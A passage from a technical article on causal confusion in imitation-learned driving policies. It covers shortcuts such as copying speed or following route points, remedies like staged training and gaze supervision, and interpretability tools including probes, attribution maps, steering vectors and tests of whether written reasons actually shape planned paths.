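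In the causal graph, the situation a moment ago, including what the driver did then, affects everything in the present image. The pedestrian is still ahead, and the light is on because the driver has already pressed the brake. The graph has an arrow from the pedestrian to the driver's next action but none from the light, which is strongly correlated with that action because both depend on the earlier moment.

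Some invented numbers show the size of the gap. In a recording of 1,000 frames, the driver brakes twice, for 50 frames each time, and the light follows the pedal by one frame. The light is on in 100 frames, and the driver is braking in 98 of them. If a mechanic now wires the light so that it is always on, the driver still brakes in only 100 of the 1,000 frames:

$$P(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})=0.98,\qquad P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=0.10$$

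The $do$ means that someone has set the light instead of observing it. Imitation learning estimates the probability without the $do$. Driving requires the one with it, because the policy's own actions now determine when the light comes on. Model A brakes only after the light comes on, and the light stays off until the car brakes. Held-out recordings do not expose the mistake, because in them too the light comes on when the driver presses the brake pedal.

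The same problem arises without a dashboard light, because driving is repetitive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the driver repeats the previous frame's action in 95% of frames. A policy that always copies the previous action is right in 950 of 1,000 frames and wrong in all 50 where the driver does something new, such as braking for a fence. Another policy uses only the current view of the street and is right 90% of the time in both kinds of frame. It gets 45 of the 50 changes right but only 900 frames right in total, so training favours the copying policy. When the copying policy drives, the previous action is its own, so it never changes what it is doing.

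A policy that copied the past except where the street required a new action would outperform both and have a lower loss. But once a network has learned to copy, only 5% of frames still produce any error, and only a tiny fraction of those show closed roads.

### The 2019 experiments

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five standard control tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to climb a hill, a simulated hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but one network in each pair also received the previous action, either as an extra number in its input or as a digit on the game screen. Every network reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. When the networks were used to control the car, robot or game, those given the previous action did worse across the tasks. They either needed many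 more demonstrations to match the other networks or never matched them. In Pong, the network given the previous action had the lower validation loss but also the lower game score.

For driving, they reproduce results by Dequan Wang and colleagues from the near-photorealistic game Grand Theft Auto V. Two policies differed only in whether they received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
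|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the recordings better but drove worse. The spreads are wide and overlap heavily for collisions, so I would rely more on this reversal than on any single figure. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, 2019) introduced a CARLA benchmark with cluttered scenes in which only part of the surroundings is causally relevant. De Haan and colleagues credit that work with confirming causal confusion in realistic driving.

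Their own remedy is to train policies for all the possible causal graphs and then find out which one works. If the input consists of $n$ separate variables, each either is or is not a cause of the expert's action, which gives $2^n$ graphs. One network covers them all:

$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big)$$

Here $X$ is the input and $G$ is a list of $n$ zeros and ones. The product $X\odot G$ removes every variable marked with a zero, and the network also receives $G$ so it can adapt to what is missing. During training, $G$ changes at random. After training, each choice of $G$ gives a policy that uses only the variables marked with a one.

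The demonstrations alone can't show which graph is right, so the method needs new evidence. In the first version, the researchers collect situations by running the mixture of policies, pick those where the policies for different graphs disagree most, and ask an expert what to do there. Graphs whose policies match the expert's answers score well. In the second version, the policy for a sampled graph runs for a whole episode, and its total reward becomes the graph's score.

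Scoring every graph is practical only for the smallest tasks. The hopping robot has 14 variables, which give 16,384 graphs. For Pong and Enduro, the researchers compressed each image to 30 numbers, which give about a billion graphs, and for UpNDown to 50, which give about a quadrillion. They therefore fit one weight per variable by linear regression on the scores so far, and use the weights to decide which graphs to try next. This makes the search feasible, but it assumes that each variable adds to the score independently of the others.

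By acting, the method found the correct causes on MountainCar and the hopping robot after tens of episodes. On Pong and UpNDown, it matched a network that had never seen the previous action. Expert queries also worked on MountainCar and the robot, and needed far fewer answers than DAgger, a method that has an expert label the situations a policy gets itself into. DAgger needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the robot for similar results. Expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert doesn't always mean scoring well.

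This is hard to apply to a car because camera images do not come as separate variables. When MountainCar's three variables were mixed with a fixed rotation, the final score fell from −137 to −145 when the search let policies act, and from −140 to −165 when it queried an expert. A driving network's internal vectors are likely to be mixed in a similar way. Letting wrong policies act also means letting them crash, which restricts the search to a simulator. The 2019 paper tests the remedy only on its synthetic tasks. It remains useful for tracing failures because a policy that drives better after losing an input was probably misusing that input.

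### Copying past motion and speed

The most common form in driving is the copycat or inertia problem, in which the policy keeps doing what the car is already doing. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which presents an open training recipe for driving policies, the usual sign is that the car brakes too late when the vehicle ahead slows down. The problem comes from ordinary driving, where the current speed largely predicts the future speed. Removing the car's past positions from the input is therefore not enough, because a single speed reading allows the same shortcut.

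A policy that learns the shortcut of staying put whenever its speed is zero may never set off from a standstill. In a hypothetical recording of a 30-second wait at a red light, 300 frames have a speed of zero, and the driver pulls away only in the last. The shortcut gives the right action in the other 299. Human drivers always set off eventually, so the recordings never show a car that fails to. When the policy stays put, its speed remains zero, which leads it to stay put again.

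An obvious repair for the blocked-road failure is to add clips of drivers stopped at barriers, but those clips also contain long stretches in which the car stays stationary. The repaired policy might therefore stop at the fence and fail to leave when the workers open it, or hesitate at ordinary traffic lights. Fail2Drive's blocked-road routes would reveal the first problem, because the car has to continue once the obstacle disappears.

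To test whether a policy is just copying its current speed, an engineer can compare it with a rule that always holds the current speed, at the moments when the recorded driver changed speed. If the policy beats the rule on average but not at those moments, its good average is weak evidence that it has learned more than copying. A more direct test keeps the images fixed and varies the speed input. The plan should change somewhat, since a faster car needs more room to stop. But it is a warning sign if the plan changes a lot with the speed input and hardly at all when an obstacle, such as a fence, is removed from the images.

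Replacing the speed with zero, the simplest form of masking, is a poor way to run this test, and trying several plausible speeds is more informative. Zero is the speed of a parked car, so the policy receives a false reading rather than no reading. And if the policy never trained without a speed input, a collapse under masking shows only that it uses speed, which it should.

The oldest remedy is to hide the misleading input at random during training, as the driving model ChauffeurNet did with the car's past motion. De Haan and colleagues tested random dropping as a comparison method. It helped on MountainCar and the hopping robot, though clearly less than their own search, and of the three Atari games it improved only UpNDown. Dropping an input stops the policy from depending on it but doesn't show it what to use instead, so the policy can end up driving worse. PrimeNet instead uses one network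 to make a prediction from the current frame alone, then feeds that prediction as an extra input to a second network that has access to the history.

KE:SAI changes the order of training instead. Its policy has 68 million parameters and receives a front-camera image, a second image from one second earlier, the current speed and, optionally, points on the route ahead. In the first of three stages, the network learns only to outline and locate what is around the car. The second stage adds a planner that receives the speed. By then the network can extract useful information from the images, so the speed is no longer the only input that is easy to learn from.

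KE:SAI's use of a second, earlier image seems to contradict the results from Grand Theft Auto, where history made driving worse. KE:SAI lists this image among the four elements central to its recipe, because a single image contains no motion and would leave the planner to infer the dynamics of the scene from the car's speed. The earlier image also shows how other road users are moving, which the car's own past positions do not. Whether history harms driving therefore depends on what it contains and on what the network has learned before getting access to it.

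### Steering towards the route's target points

Many policies receive their route as target points, positions on the intended path. KE:SAI's target points are 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. In the recordings, such points lie where the driver later went, so steering towards them is easier than interpreting the images. Steering towards a target point even when it is off the road is a sign that the policy relies on the points instead of the images.

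For the car at the fence, this may be the most likely explanation in this section. A navigation system that has no record of the closure puts its target points on the far side of the fence, and a policy that follows them drives through it. An engineer can test for this with little effort by keeping the images fixed and moving the points, first sideways onto the pavement, then into an open side street. If the path follows the points onto the pavement, the policy has this bias. If the car stops at the fence once the points beyond it are gone, the policy can respond to the fence, and the route signal was overriding that response. If the car still drives on, something else is the cause.

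KE:SAI withholds target points until the third stage, when the perception network is frozen and only the planner is trained. Even then, each point is dropped with 91% probability, so $0.91^3\approx 75\%$ of samples contain no target point. If the drops are independent, all three points survive in fewer than one sample in a thousand. The planner has to work from the images nearly all the time, and uses a point mainly to choose a branch at a fork. With the same compute, this order worked better than supplying target points from the start.

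Removing the target points leaves the policy with no indication of which way to go at a fork, where some drivers went left and others right. A regression loss, which penalises distance from the recorded path, then favours the average of the two paths, which runs between the lanes. KE:SAI therefore uses a diffusion planner, a network that generates a path from random noise and can produce one of several options rather than their average.

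The averaging can also mislead diagnosis. Suppose half the drivers in a set of clips from closed streets turned left before the fence and half turned right. A policy that produces a single path under a regression loss could learn the average of the two, which runs straight into the fence. The policy would appear to ignore the fence or follow its target points, but moving the points or changing the speed would not help. Training on clips of drivers turning the same way might help, as might using a planner that can represent both turns.

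Target points can also mislead because they are too few. According to the summary in KE:SAI's *Talks* of a September 2026 talk by Andreas Geiger, who worked on Fail2Drive, the simulated experts that generate demonstrations often have information that the policy lacks. They react to hazards hidden from the car's sensors, and they receive a fuller description of the route than the policy's sparse target points. When the cause of the expert's action is missing from the input, the policy can only learn from whatever happened to accompany the action. The project LEAD limited the expert to what the policy could perceive and supplied denser target points, and infractions fell sharply without any change to the network's design. The summary does not separate the effects of the two changes. Denser points would probably not help at the fence, where all of them would lie on the closed route.

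### Supervising attention and plans

Another approach adds information about the cause to the training signal. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used the driver's eyes. They recorded 71 minutes of people driving in CARLA with an eye tracker under the monitor. The data contain 20 demonstrations each of ten driving tasks, which the researchers picked for their potential to cause confusion. Around each point where the driver looked, they placed a soft spot on a mask of the image. They included looks from shortly before and after the frame at reduced strength, so that lingering looks count for more than quick glances. The training loss is

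$$L=L_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{gaze}}$$

where $L_{\text{gaze}}$ is the squared difference between this mask and a map of where the image network is most active. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the match counts. The policy needs no eye tracker once training is over.

GABRIL's driving score was 8.2% higher than plain imitation's on routes from the training data and 8.5% higher on routes with new weather and lighting. The abstract's 76% figure for CARLA compares GABRIL's improvement with that of other methods, and does not mean that driving improved by 76%. The researchers trained one policy per method and tested it on 40 sampled routes of each kind, so part of an 8% difference could be chance.

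The Atari results come from more runs, with eight networks trained for each method in each of 15 games. With the previous action printed on the screen, gaze supervision raised the average score by 27.1% over plain imitation. OREO, which hides whole objects at random, raised it by 11.3%, and a method that uses gaze to decide what to drop raised it by 17.9%. Combining that method with gaze supervision raised it by 32.7%. In two games, most of the gain remained when only a fifth of the gaze data was available, which matters because eye-tracking data is expensive to collect.

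Gaze works here because the misleading digit appears in a part of the screen that the players don't look at. A car's speed has no comparable location in the image, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address the copycat problem. In a fence case, the method would more naturally be used against a visual shortcut, such as a policy that responds to warning lights and misses the barrier behind them. It would still assume that the driver looked at what mattered rather than at the lights.

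In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) trace wrong cues to the recorded path that the network learns to reproduce. Drivers wander within their lane through, for example, habit or imprecise steering, and the network may associate this wandering with irrelevant details of the scene. The paper therefore adds three training signals based on what the network perceives. The first replaces points on the recorded path with nearby points on the lane's centreline. The second makes the network choose between the left, current and right lanes before it plans. The third penalises a plan that overlaps with the predicted position of another road user.

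On Bench2Drive, the full method scored 78.08 with a success rate of 48.64%, against 42.35 and 15.00% for VAD-Base, the policy its network is modelled on. The two policies differ in several ways, so the step-by-step test on merging and overtaking routes, which uses a single design, is more informative.

| Training signal | Average distance from recorded path (m) | Merging success (%) | Overtaking success (%) |
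|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.87 | 16.46 | 13.33 |
| Imitation and centrelines | 0.78 | 24.44 | 26.25 |
| The same, plus lane choice | 0.75 | 23.75 | 44.44 |
| The same, plus overlap penalty | 0.77 | 35.00 | 73.33 |
| The three new signals without imitation | 2.89 | 31.25 | 35.56 |

In the last row, without the imitation loss, the plans were more than three times as far from the recorded paths, yet the car succeeded more than twice as often as with imitation alone. The recordings still had some influence, because the correct lane choice is determined by where the driver ended up.

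It is harder to say whether the gains come from less causal confusion, because Huang and colleagues did not vary a suspect input and measure the response, and information about lanes and collisions would help even a policy that was not confused. The signals also interact. Without the other two signals, the overlap penalty improved merging to 25.00% but reduced overtaking to 6.67%, probably because the car became too cautious around stationary obstacles. The full method also scored much worse than VAD-Base on comfort, 12.37 against 46.01. The penalty can help with the fence only if the network detects the fence as an object, and Huang and colleagues name this dependence on perception as the main limitation.

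### Whether more data removes the problem

In principle, the answer depends on whether the cause is visible. Let $C$ be the true cause of the driver's action $A$, and $N$ something that merely accompanies it. If the input shows $C$ completely, then

$$P(A\mid C,N)=P(A\mid C)$$

and $N$ adds nothing. With enough varied data, a sufficiently flexible network should learn to ignore it. But if the camera sometimes misses $C$, for instance a pedestrian behind a van, then the fact that the car is already braking does help to predict the driver's next action. The best possible predictor uses that cue however many clips there are. More data of the same kind makes the policy better at using it.

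Even when the policy can observe the true cause, the data must contain cases where the cue or the cause occurs without the other. Recording twice as many hours of ordinary driving doubles the number of such cases but leaves their share of the loss unchanged. The extra cases may still help, because a network can learn a pattern from 1,000 examples that it missed in 10.

The 2019 experiments also gave mixed results. In some tasks, networks that received the previous action as input caught up with those that did not when trained on many more demonstrations, but in other tasks they did not catch up at any dataset size tested. The experiments used small networks on simple tasks, so they do not show how a large driving policy would behave.

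KE:SAI's comparison with NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 is more recent evidence against relying on scale. KE:SAI trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, in under a day on eight data-centre processors. NVIDIA used 80,000 hours of selected driving, about 44 times as much. KE:SAI's policy still outperformed both Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, in the AlpaSim simulator. On six benchmarks, the same policy, with unchanged weights, performed about as well as the best published policies trained only by imitation.

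The result shows that careful training can make up for having much less data, at least in that simulator. It doesn't show that shortcuts explain the difference, because the two policies also differ in design, and KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped it with the simulator's images. NVIDIA has not released its training recipe, so outsiders cannot check which countermeasures it used. KE:SAI has published its code and a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones. Other researchers could therefore train the same policy on 1,800 hours and on much more, with and without the staged inputs, which would test the effect of scale far better than comparing two companies' models.

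The summary of Geiger's talks reports that reinforcement learning in reconstructed dangerous scenes cut collisions by 45% and had the same effect as 14 times more pre-training data. This implies that more recordings make a policy safer, but that a much smaller amount of targeted experience can have the same effect. In the fence case, the most useful clips would be those in which the car approaches at normal speed, the route leads straight on, and the driver stops anyway, because in almost every ordinary hour of driving the speed, the route and the open road all point to the same action.

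## Examining and changing the policy's internal features

Suppose the engineer has closed the gap in the fence, moved the target points and varied the speed reading, and the car still drives on. Either the network never forms an internal signal for the fence, or it forms one that has no effect on the path. A policy that can't recognise barriers needs different training clips from one that recognises them but never learned to stop. Scene tests compare only inputs with paths, so they can't distinguish the two cases. The engineer has to examine the activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for a given input.

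### Which parts of the image the plan depends on

An attribution map shows how much each region of the camera images contributed to a plan. Some methods work backwards through the network from the plan to the pixels. Others hide parts of the images and record how the plan changes. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, hid parts of the images for three planners that each receive six camera views. They cut the images into small patches and searched for a set of patches $S$ with a high value of

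$$F(S)=-\lambda_1\lVert\hat y(S)-\hat y\rVert+\lambda_2\lVert\hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\rVert$$

Here $\hat y$ is the plan from the complete images $V$, $\hat y(S)$ is the plan when only the patches in $S$ are visible, and $\hat y(V\setminus S)$ is the plan when those patches are hidden. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two terms. $F$ is high when $S$ alone nearly reproduces the plan and hiding $S$ changes it a lot. The search first adds whole groups of neighbouring patches, always choosing the group that raises $F$ most, and then ranks the patches inside each group. A patch's score on the map is the amount it added to $F$.

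Because a map can look sensible and still be wrong, Yang and colleagues tested theirs by hiding patches in order of importance and measuring how much of the original plan remained. A lower score means a better map. On the planner BridgeAD, their maps scored 0.210. Maps from RISE, which hides patches at random, scored 0.424, and maps from EAGLE, a search that takes almost five times as long, scored 0.151. Two maps of the same plan can therefore differ by a factor of two or more in how well they identify what the plan depends on. As with erased road users, part of the change in the plan may come from the edit itself.

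*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes other ways an attribution map can mislead. In the planner GTRS, the design of the image network produces strong attribution near the image centre, which can hide the real signal. The centre usually shows the road ahead, so an engineer could mistake this artefact for a response to the fence. A feature may also depend on lighting, the general layout of the street or the speed reading, none of which has a location in the image. The planner's scores can also depend on what is absent from the scene. For example, GTRS predicts a separate score for obeying traffic lights, which is highest when the scene contains no traffic light. If the planner rates the path through the fence as safe because no danger signal is present, there is very little for the map to mark.

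Yang and colleagues also tested whether the distribution of attribution in a map predicts bad plans, without anyone having to interpret the map. They expected worse plans when a plan relied on very little of the input. They computed three statistics: how evenly attribution spreads over all six images (entropy), how widely it spreads within each image (spatial variance), and how unequally it divides among the cameras (a Gini coefficient). They then used regression to combine the three into a risk score, and tested it open-loop on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

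| Planner | Rank correlation with path error | Collision AUROC, map statistics | Collision AUROC, object layout only | Collision AUROC, map statistics on unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.310 | 0.768 | 0.611 | 0.763 |
| UniAD | 0.299 | 0.770 | 0.552 | 0.782 |
| GenAD | 0.307 | 0.765 | 0.635 | 0.779 |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen plan with a collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen plan without one, so 0.5 is chance. The number and arrangement of visible objects predicted collisions much less well, which suggests that the maps capture more than how crowded the street is. RISE maps also predicted collisions, though less strongly than the original maps, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73.

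The predictions are still rough for individual plans. When Yang and colleagues flagged the 10% of plans with the highest predicted risk in unseen scenes, they caught 40–42% of the 10% with the largest path errors. This is about four times the rate expected by chance, but about six in ten flags were wrong. Computing one map takes between three and 21 minutes, depending on the planner, so the method is suitable for searching logs but too slow for warnings in the car. The statistics also don't identify the cause of an error. Entropy was the best single predictor for BridgeAD and UniAD, and spatial variance was the best for GenAD, but the engineer couldn't tell from either whether the network had detected the fence.

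### Whether the network represents the obstacle

A probe addresses that question more directly. It is a simple classifier that the engineer trains on activations while the policy stays fixed. In the fence case, the engineer would collect images of the same streets with and without a fence, record the activation vector $h$ at one layer, and fit

$$P(\text{fence}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. High accuracy on new streets shows that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to detect the fence. Low accuracy is less conclusive, because the layer may hold the information in a more complicated form.

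*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) studies six small models that give text answers to questions about images. Two are training variants of the same model, and one had extra training on driving. The researchers rendered CARLA scenes that were identical except for one property, such as the presence of a pedestrian or a traffic barrel ahead, at distances from 5 to 50 metres. Up to 20 metres, probes detected both objects almost perfectly from the middle layers of the vision network onwards. Accuracy was lower at 30 metres and beyond, especially for the barrel, which covers 34 by 43 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image at 30 metres.

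A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 32 metres to stop at a comfortable 3 m/s², so it must brake much harder if the network represents an obstacle clearly only at 20 metres. A fence across the whole street is larger than a barrel and should be easier to detect, but the engineer would still have to probe at several distances.

The study also found cases in which the model had the information but did not use it. When asked which indicator was flashing on a truck five metres ahead, InternVL3.5 answered at close to chance level, while a probe on its last layer was almost perfect. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, as distinct from a perceptual failure, in which the probe fails too. The models in this study answered questions and did not drive, but the distinction also applies to the fence example.

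A policy can encode information without using it. Suppose one layer of a small network outputs $f$, which is 1 if there is a fence, and $r$, which is 1 if the route leads straight on. The next layer sets the speed to $0\cdot f+10\cdot r$ metres per second. A probe can recover $f$ perfectly, but on a straight route the car drives at 10 metres per second whether or not there is a fence. Real networks have many more dimensions, and most of what a probe could recover from a layer may have no effect on the path.

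In *Interpreting the Planning and Reasoning Ability of Imitation Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues used probes to study what a policy learns as its training set grows. They trained policies on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 scenes from Waymo's motion dataset, with four random seeds for each size. The policies received object positions and maps instead of images. The probes predicted which of 64 grid cells the car itself, or another vehicle, would occupy one to four seconds later. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw input, since a network can pass on information without processing it.

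Information about the car's own future levelled off early, with probe accuracy of at least 40% at every time step. Information about other vehicles kept growing relative to the raw input but remained weak, with F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) below 20% even at 10,000 scenes. Driving in simulation followed a similar pattern. Average progress towards the goal in unseen scenes rose from 75% to 86% by 1,000 scenes and then stopped improving, while the rate of collisions with vehicles kept falling, from 19.0% to 6.9%.

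With more data, the policies collided less and represented other vehicles better. The experiment can't establish that the better representation reduced collisions, because nobody changed one to see what happened to the other. Jeon and colleagues leave that step to future work. The results do suggest that a policy can plan its own path well long before it represents other road users well, so a good average path is poor evidence that the policy represents a fence.

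### Changing a feature and measuring the path

To show that the policy uses a feature, the engineer has to change it inside the network and let the remaining layers compute a new path. The simplest change adds a vector to the activations:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction associated with a feature and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. One common choice for $v$ is the average difference between activations with and without the feature. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to extract such a vector from pairs of images. If $b$ is a measure of the path, such as its length beyond the fence, then for small $\alpha$

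$$b(h+\alpha v)-b(h)\approx\alpha\,\nabla b(h)\cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla b(h)$ measures how sensitive the path is to each activation. In the invented network, this gradient is zero along the fence direction, so even a large $\alpha$ leaves the car's speed unchanged. Together with an accurate probe, that result would be good evidence that the network represents the fence without using it, at least at that layer.

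Theodoridis and colleagues used their probes' weights as $v$. Moving the activations towards "no person" made one model leave the pedestrian out of its description, which otherwise stayed mostly accurate. Steering failed for the direction in which a pedestrian or bicycle was facing, which the probes had also detected poorly.

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied three networks that forecast the paths of road users, an output closer to driving. To build a speed vector, they computed the differences between activations from fast and slow examples and extracted the main direction of variation. Adding this vector, scaled by $\alpha$, changed the forecast speed almost in proportion to $\alpha$ over a range of plus or minus 50%. In one example, increasing the speed also changed the forecast route so that it still fitted the lanes.

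They also tested whether steering could correct a systematic error. They altered the validation recordings so that road users moved at about half their original speed, which made the model, trained on normal speeds, forecast motion that was too fast. Steering with a setting of −50, or roughly 50% less speed, reduced the average path error from 3.27 to 1.17 metres without retraining. A setting of −30 gave 1.69 metres and −70 gave 1.81. The researchers knew the size of the error in advance because they had created it, whereas an engineer facing a new failure would not.

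Some of the directions nearly coincided despite their different names. The speed vector lay 11.5 degrees from the acceleration vector and 10.9 degrees from the vector that leads from "pedestrian" to "vehicle". Both angles correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.98, so adding "vehicle" is almost the same as adding "fast". Likewise, if an engineer added a "barrier" direction and the car stopped, they might have added little more than "slow".

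A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for cleaner directions without choosing the features in advance. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x\approx Dz$$

where each column of $D$ is a direction and only a few entries of $z$ may differ from zero. The hope is that each entry then stands for one recognisable thing. Taş and Wagner used such autoencoders to refine their vectors, which made the response to $\alpha$ slightly more linear but left speed and acceleration only 9.5 degrees apart.

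Motzkus and Bernhard inserted an autoencoder into GTRS, just before the part of the network that scores candidate paths. It has 256 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once. They interpreted each feature by looking at the scenes that activated it most, and measured its effect by replacing its value with its average over the dataset and recomputing the scores. Features that respond to a car ahead influenced the predicted collision scores, as they should. One of them also influenced the predicted score for obeying traffic lights, an accidental association of the kind that causal confusion produces. The researchers attribute this to the recordings, in which scenes with a car close ahead are often at junctions.

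They then set features 177, 59 and 71 to zero. They chose feature 177 because it negatively influenced several scores, and the other two because both correlated with feature 177 and also influenced several scores.

| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Autoencoder unchanged | Three features set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Drivable ground | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
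| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original GTRS, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524, so the edited planner also beat the original. But inserting an autoencoder itself disturbs the planner. Five autoencoders of the same type, with no features set to zero, scored from 0.418 to 0.552, and even the worst of them reproduced 98% of the variation in the activations. The best scored only 0.028 above the original, so distortion alone probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Setting three other, equally active features to zero would be a useful control. The loss of progress also matters, because a planner that has become more cautious everywhere may stop at the fence without responding to it.

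Some driving policies are vision-language-action models, which are built on a language model and can write text as well as plan a path. Their vocabulary offers another way to find directions. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) searches the language model inside navigation policies of this kind for fixed vectors that favour particular words, then changes how much those vectors contribute. An engineer could try this with words such as "barrier" or "closed", although a vector that favours a word may not affect the path.

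### Whether written reasons explain the path

Vision-language-action models can output written reasons, so it seems an engineer could read why the car drove on instead of examining the policy's internal features. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents NVIDIA's policy of that name, which writes a short reason and then plans a path. NVIDIA's researchers found that some explanations in earlier driving datasets were vague about the action, some cited irrelevant background such as sunny weather, and some mentioned events that happened only after the decision, because the labeller had watched the whole clip.

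They built their own dataset, Chain of Causation, around single moments of decision. They used rules to select clips in which the driver reacts to something or prepares to. When the driver reacts, the decision moment is usually set half a second before the car's motion begins to change. A labeller lists possible causes using only the two seconds before that moment. The labeller then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's first decision from a fixed list of seven speed decisions and eight steering decisions, and writes a reason that refers only to the listed causes and to any route or traffic rules that apply. A second person checks each label, and experienced auditors check 10–20% again.

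People verify roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 label the rest under the same rule about past and future. GPT-5 was also used to measure quality by answering true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and its answers agreed with human judgements 92% of the time. By this measure, the structured reasons scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. However, the labeller infers the driver's reason from the video and never asks the driver, so even a perfect score wouldn't confirm the driver's actual reason.

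The categories may also matter in the fence case. The category for stopping at a fixed constraint lists stop lines, red lights, and school-bus and railway rules, but no barrier across the road. The roadworks category, "bypass construction objects", covers drivers who slow down, move over or change lane. A labeller could still fit a closed street into one of these categories, but the scheme seems likely to produce many reasons for going around cones and few for turning back at a fence.

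After training the network on these reasons, NVIDIA's researchers used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the reason and the path, and measured agreement rose by 37%. Agreement doesn't show that the path depends on the reason, because the network could derive both from the images. Testing for dependence requires changing the text of the reason while keeping the images the same.

Manalu and colleagues did this with four driving models: Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. They deleted each model's reason, replaced it with meaningless filler, reversed the decision in it, or inserted a decision from another scene. For example, "nudge left" became "nudge right". Any change of wording can move the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

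$$\Delta_T=d(a_T,a)-d(a_{\text{paraphrase}},a)$$

Here $a$ is the path that follows the model's own reason, $a_T$ is the path after edit $T$, and $d$ is the distance between two paths. Across models and benchmarks, changing the reason's meaning moved the paths only slightly compared with blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras is an extreme change, so this comparison doesn't show that the text had no effect. A policy that ignores a false reason and follows its cameras may also be driving more safely. But if the path barely changes when the reason is reversed, the engineer can't treat the reason as the cause of the path.

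The models differ in how text could influence the path. AutoVLA generates its path in the same sequence as the text, while ORION's planner receives a separate internal vector instead of the written words. The version of Alpamayo-R1 in this test had only supervised training, but Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning, so weak dependence on the text is not limited to models without reinforcement learning.

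Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, compared how well models answer questions about a driving scene with how well they plan a path through it. They wrote 7,285 questions about which road users affect the car and what would happen if the scene were different, and built 1,000 reference paths for the altered scenes. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Across models, accuracy on the questions did not correlate with accuracy on the paths. When a prompt described a change, such as a light turning red, most models overreacted or left their planned path unchanged. This is weaker evidence than editing the model's own reason, because only ten of the models were driving models and the prompt described a scene that the cameras did not show.

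A different design might make the path depend more closely on the text. In *Counterfactual VLA* (2025), the model proposes a sequence of simple driving actions, reasons about their likely consequences, and revises them before it generates the path. Reversing the revised actions would test whether the path follows them.

### From internal findings to training clips

The results from these tools can narrow the search for relevant clips, although none of the tools identifies the clips that produced a feature. If probes detect the fence only at short range, the engineer can look for clips in which barriers are visible from far away. If probes detect the fence reliably but adding the fence direction leaves the path unchanged, more images of fences are unlikely to help unless the fence also changes what the driver does. If a car ahead affects the traffic-light score, useful clips separate the two,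 such as those with a car ahead at a green light or an empty lane at a red light.

An input that a planner ignores can also reveal a gap in its training data. In iPad, the other planner that Motzkus and Bernhard examined, removing the rear camera left the internal features unchanged. They suggest that nothing in the training data required the planner to use it. An engineer who wanted the car to reverse away from a fence would therefore need training clips in which the correct action depends on the rear view.

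The engineer can also rank training clips by how strongly they activate a feature. This finds clips that the network represents similarly to the failure, but a clip can activate a feature strongly without having helped to create it. Finding out whether it did requires training data attribution or retraining.

A change to the policy's internal features that works in one street may fail in another because the gradient $\nabla b(h)$ depends on the scene. In an invented example, one unit of a "stop" direction shortens the path by 4 metres at the fence on a clear day, by 0.5 metres in rain, and by 3 metres on an open street where the car should keep going. A change strong enough to work in the rain would then make the car brake unnecessarily on the open street.

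The training data also affect how well steering works. Taş and Wagner trained the same forecasting network on a second dataset, Argoverse 2, with recordings of the same length. Probes identified speed classes with 75% accuracy, compared with 95% on Waymo's data, and the fit between steering strength and change in speed fell from an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.28. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) shows how steering can fail partway through a robot's task. The activations stayed close to those of normal successes throughout the steered runs that succeeded. In failed runs, they moved only part of the way toward that pattern or returned to the pattern of the original failures, even though the steering was still on.

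## Estimating which training clips produced an action

Scene edits and probes can show an engineer what kind of clip to look for, but a training set of a million clips may contain thousands of that kind. Influence scores can rank these clips once the engineer has chosen a target, the single number whose change the scores estimate.

### Choosing the target

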